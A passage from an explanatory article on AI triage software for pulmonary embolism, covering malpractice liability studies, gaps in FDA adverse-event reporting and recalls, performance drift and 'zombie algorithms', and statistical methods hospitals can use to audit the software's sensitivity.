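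Other experiments had similar results. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues examined the same question in legal systems where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, decide liability.

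This gives radiologists a reason to accept alerts they doubt, especially since *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently in the image archive. Northwell's radiologists rightly rejected 154 alerts. More nervous radiologists might have accepted some of them, and those patients might have been given blood thinners they didn't need.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the case of the man with chest pain. In Bernstein's cases a radiologist had read the scan, and nobody has published a similar test of a hospital that let software replace the radiologist's reading. Real jurors also hear opposing experts and discuss the case with one another.

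It's unclear whether any patient has sued over triage software, because most malpractice claims end without a verdict, settlements are often confidential, and a complaint about a missed clot can name the doctor and hospital without mentioning the software. Berlin's figures from Cook County, Illinois, suggest that lawsuits have followed each new technology sooner than the last. The first suit took more than ten years for ultrasound, eight for CT and four for MRI, and triage software went on sale eight years ago.

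### Why missed clots rarely reach the FDA

The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. According to the FDA, manufacturers and user facilities such as hospitals must follow its reporting rules, while anyone else can report voluntarily. The rules cover deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two thirds of the reports concerned two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose meter. Only two reports, one malfunction and one injury, came under the FDA's product code for triage software. At Northwell alone, triage software missed 483 embolisms in 17 months, but radiologists found those clots, so there was usually no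 injury to report.

Even when a miss causes harm, it may not count as a malfunction, for the same reason that it doesn't prove a defect. Babic and colleagues explain that only a comparison across many patients can show that a program is performing badly, but the database collects reports about individual events. They also describe a triage program that doctors ignore because they find it useless, a problem nobody would think to report.

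One case they found resembles a missed clot. A patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, software that analyses blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterisation. The company reported an injury but, after investigating, blamed a human analyst. Similarly, the hospital that sent the man home could decide that the unread scan harmed him, not the software, and file nothing.

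Submitted reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 gave the event's location, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. The database also doesn't record how often hospitals use each product, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. A company may have many reports just because it is diligent about reporting.

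*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports for standalone medical software from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. A software recall often means a correction or a warning to users, and the product stays in use. The recall rate was 2.1% for standalone software and 12.1% for software combined with hardware. It was 2.6% for devices with a published clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, this second gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

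Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. A hospital may therefore wait a long time for a public warning about its software.

### Software that gets worse, and "zombie algorithms"

A program can become less accurate even if nobody changes its code, which researchers call drift. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), which opposed Harrison.ai's petition, lists new scanners, different scanning protocols and changes in the patient population among the causes. For example, if a hospital starts using less contrast dye for its CTPAs, clots might become harder for the software to detect but not much harder for radiologists.

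Outside radiology, the University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and reminds doctors to discuss those patients' wishes with them. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check found its predictions had become 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told an agency panel that he didn't believe any American health system could validate a clinical algorithm after putting it into use.

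In February 2026 the trade press began to write about "zombie algorithms". Radiology Business' *Radiology a 'case study for why AI won't replace human workers'* (2026), a newsletter, credited the warning about them to Columbia University scientists writing in *Health Affairs*. Columbia Nursing's *Health Care’s AI Bubble Needs to Burst* (2026) summarises their financial argument as a prediction that many AI companies will fail and leave hospitals to deal with the aftermath. Awesome Capital's *Viewpoint* (2026), which reposts a Becker's summary, adds that hospitals would be stuck with contracts and algorithms based on old data. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why ‘Boring’ AI Could Save Healthcare When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI in clinical use that has not been properly tested and that nobody understands or is accountable for.

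These accounts contain no example of a zombie stroke or embolism program. If a triage company failed, software that depended on its cloud service would stop sending alerts. A program that ran entirely on the hospital's server could keep running for years without updates while the scanners around it changed. That case is closer to what the Columbia group had in mind.

### A workable audit

Where radiologists read every scan, a hospital can check its software mostly with data it already has.

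The simplest check is to compare the number of scans taken each day with the number analysed. This would have revealed the routing fault in Dublin within days, and would show at once if a vendor's cloud service had stopped.

The hospital can then compare each software result with the radiologist's final report and have an expert settle disagreements, as Northwell did. Where reports are free text, a language model can extract the diagnosis. The practice Radiology Partners monitors its AI this way, according to Radiology Business.

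A second radiologist has to reread a random sample of unflagged scans, without seeing the earlier results, to find clots that both the first radiologist and the software missed. Small samples give limited reassurance. If the second radiologist rereads 300 scans with negative reports and finds no clot, the true rate of missed clots could still be as high as 1%, or 100 patients in 10,000 scans.

The calculation for detecting a fall in sensitivity is more demanding because only patients with a clot count. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of embolisms needed is roughly:

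n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²

The constants give the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table starts from Northwell's sensitivity of 85% and assumes that 7% of scans show a clot, as in Northwell's emergency departments. It compares a small hospital that performs 100 CTPAs a month with a system that performs 1,900, about Northwell's volume.

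| Sensitivity falls from 85% to | Embolisms needed | CTPAs needed | Time at 100 a month | Time at 1,900 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 342 | 4,900 | 4 years | 11 weeks |
| 75% | 91 | 1,300 | 13 months | 3 weeks |
| 65% | 25 | 360 | under 4 months | 6 days |

A small hospital would take more than a year to notice that its software had started missing 25% of clots instead of 15%. It could find out sooner by pooling its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version, which is a good argument for the national registry that the American College of Radiology wants.

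Small hospitals can also watch cruder signals, such as the share of scans flagged, which was about 9% at Northwell. A drop to 4% in the month after a new scanner arrived would be worth investigating, even though a change in the patients might explain it. Before accepting a software update, a hospital can run the new version on a few hundred stored scans with known diagnoses. This test would not detect problems caused by a new scanner, because the stored scans come from the old one.

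Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have tried to formalise these decisions. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* (2026), a Greek news report, describes their framework, AEGIS, published in October. It uses rules fixed in advance to approve, conditionally approve, refer for clinical review, or reject each new version of a medical AI model. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use may need reviewing again.

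### Auditing without radiologists

All of these comparisons except the crude signals depend on a radiologist's reading. If a hospital let software close negative CTPAs, it would still learn which alerts were false because somebody would read the flagged scans, but it would not learn which clots the software had missed.

Suppose sensitivity at such a hospital fell from 85% to 75%. In 1,000 scans with 70 embolisms, the number of correct alerts would drop from about 60 to 53, a difference that chance could easily produce. About seven more patients would go home with an untreated clot. Some would come back, but others would go to a different hospital or die at home of what looked like a heart attack. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and RSNA told the FDA that there was no definable mechanism to ensure that autonomous algorithms keep performing well over time, according to AuntMinnie's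 *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

A hospital could create one by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the software closed. They would have to read about 1,500 to detect the same fall to 75%. A system with Northwell's volume could do this every six months by reading about one closed scan in seven, so it would still save most of the work. A hospital with 100 CTPAs a month would need 16 months to collect 1,500 closed scans, and its radiologists would have to read every one.
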